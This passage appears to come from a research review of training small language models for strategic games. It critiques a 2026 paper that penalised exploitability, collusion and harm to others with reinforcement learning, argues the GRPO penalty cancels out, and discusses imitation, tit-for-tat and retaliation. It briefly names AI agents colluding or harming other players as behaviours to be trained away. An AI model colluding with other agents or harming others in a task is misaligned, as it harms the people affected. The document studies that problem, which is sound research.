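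In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) trained two small language models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, to imitate about 32,000 example games by expert strategies, including tit-for-tat. They then used reinforcement learning with penalties for being exploitable, colluding and harming others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the extra payoff that hostile opponents gained over the Qwen model fell from 5.0 to 3.1 after imitation and to 1.25 after reinforcement learning.

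It is doubtful whether the penalties caused the second drop. GRPO compares several playthroughs of the same game, so a penalty $P$ that is the same for all of them cancels out:

$$(u_r - P) - \overline{(u - P)} = u_r - \bar u$$

Here $u_r$ is the payoff in playthrough $r$ and the bar denotes the average. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this problem and say they avoid it by calculating the exploitability penalty separately for each playthrough. But their published algorithm subtracts one shared penalty from all playthroughs, so the penalties would have no effect. They also report no results for a model trained on payoffs alone, so the improvement could come from ordinary reinforcement learning against the chosen opponents.

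Their results for imitation are mixed. It made the Qwen model less exploitable in the prisoner's dilemma and Gemma less exploitable in a simple form of poker. In a negotiation game, however, hostile opponents' extra payoff against Gemma rose from 0.06 to 6.03, apparently because the model had learned to concede too readily. The effects of imitation may also not last. Piche and colleagues' models had some cooperative habits from the start, but training on individual rewards removed them. Such training would probably also remove cooperation learned through further imitation, unless the imitation continued throughout training, as it did in PRIMAL, or taught the models to retaliate.

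There is some indirect evidence against varied training. Playing against many earlier versions of itself did not make a model cooperative without the added term in Advantage Alignment, perhaps because those versions hardly ever retaliated. Varying the environment may not be enough either, since Leibo and colleagues' peaceful gatherers usually lost out when they met aggressive ones. Including partners that already play tit-for-tat is more promising. With the ten-round payoffs above, tit-for-tat does better than constant defection once more than about 6% of partners play it. A language model would still have to discover tit-for-tat during training, and whether it would do so is an open question.
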